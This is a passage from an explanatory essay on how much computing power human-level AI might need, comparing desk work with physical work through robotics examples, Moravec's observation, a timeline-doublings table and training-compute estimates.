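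Robots were further behind people in physical skills, at least in the better-known demonstrations of 2025. That April, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training, though they did not always succeed. Driving was more advanced, and by that spring Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities. But a car has only a few controls, while a hand has more than 20 joints and has to adjust its grip by touch.

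This pattern supports treating desk work as a separate target. A system that miscounts mugs can still help make progress on famous problems in mathematics, so reasoning doesn't always require human-level perception and movement. Hans Moravec noticed the same pattern in 1988, when he wrote that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to the hundreds of millions of years evolution had spent improving those older skills.

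The pattern is much weaker evidence about which brain regions a machine could omit. A language model has no separate part that corresponds to the visual cortex or cerebellum, and it learned largely from text that people with whole brains wrote. Its failures on pictures could come from a lack of suitable training data or from the way it converts images into numbers, so they don't show that seeing takes more compute than proving theorems. The small benefit from extra reasoning suggests that a lack of that kind of compute, at least, is not the problem.

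Robots don't show that movement needs a great deal of compute either. One of Physical Intelligence's earlier models, which folded laundry, had about 3.3 billion connection weights and could run on a single gaming graphics card. Such a card performs about 8e13 FLOP/s, roughly a fiftieth of the 3.9e15 FLOP/s for physical work. The robot was far less skilled than a person, so this doesn't establish how much compute human dexterity takes. But it suggests that progress in robotics has depended heavily on data and training methods, not just on computer speed.

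### The effect on timelines

Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by asking when enough compute will be available. If the amount of compute a given budget buys doubles at a steady rate, leaving out regions moves that date forward by

years earlier = log2(k) × years per doubling

where k is the factor by which the estimate falls. If it falls by half, the date moves by one doubling. The table compares the effect of several factors at two illustrative rates. Chips alone might double in value for money every two and a half years, while the total compute available to a company that is also spending more each year might double every six months.

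| Factor k | Doublings | Years, at 2.5 years per doubling | Years, at 6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (physical work to desk work) | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 (Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17) | 13.3 | 33 | 6.6 |

The choice of regions can therefore matter to a forecast that relies on slow improvements in chips, but uncertainty about how much compute each neuron and synapse needs matters much more. Even a factor of 5 is only about 2.3 doublings, less than a fifth of the 13.3 doublings in Carlsmith's range.

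There may already be enough compute to run a human-level system. At the 2020 price of about $10,000 for a V100, the 2.1e15 FLOP/s for desk work would have cost about $210,000 and the 3.9e15 FLOP/s for physical work about $390,000, ignoring memory. Carlsmith thought in 2020 that enough FLOP/s probably already existed, but that the arrival date of human-level AI was still very uncertain because nobody knew how to build the software.

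The estimates bear more directly on training. A simple way to use them is to multiply the brain's FLOP/s by the time a person spends growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, which gives 2.0e24 FLOPs for desk work and 3.7e24 for physical work. The difference is again 0.8 of a doubling, which would be small compared with the extra compute needed if AI learns inefficiently. GPT-3 learned from almost 1,000 times as much language as a person does, and a training method that needed 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute would delay the date by 10 doublings.
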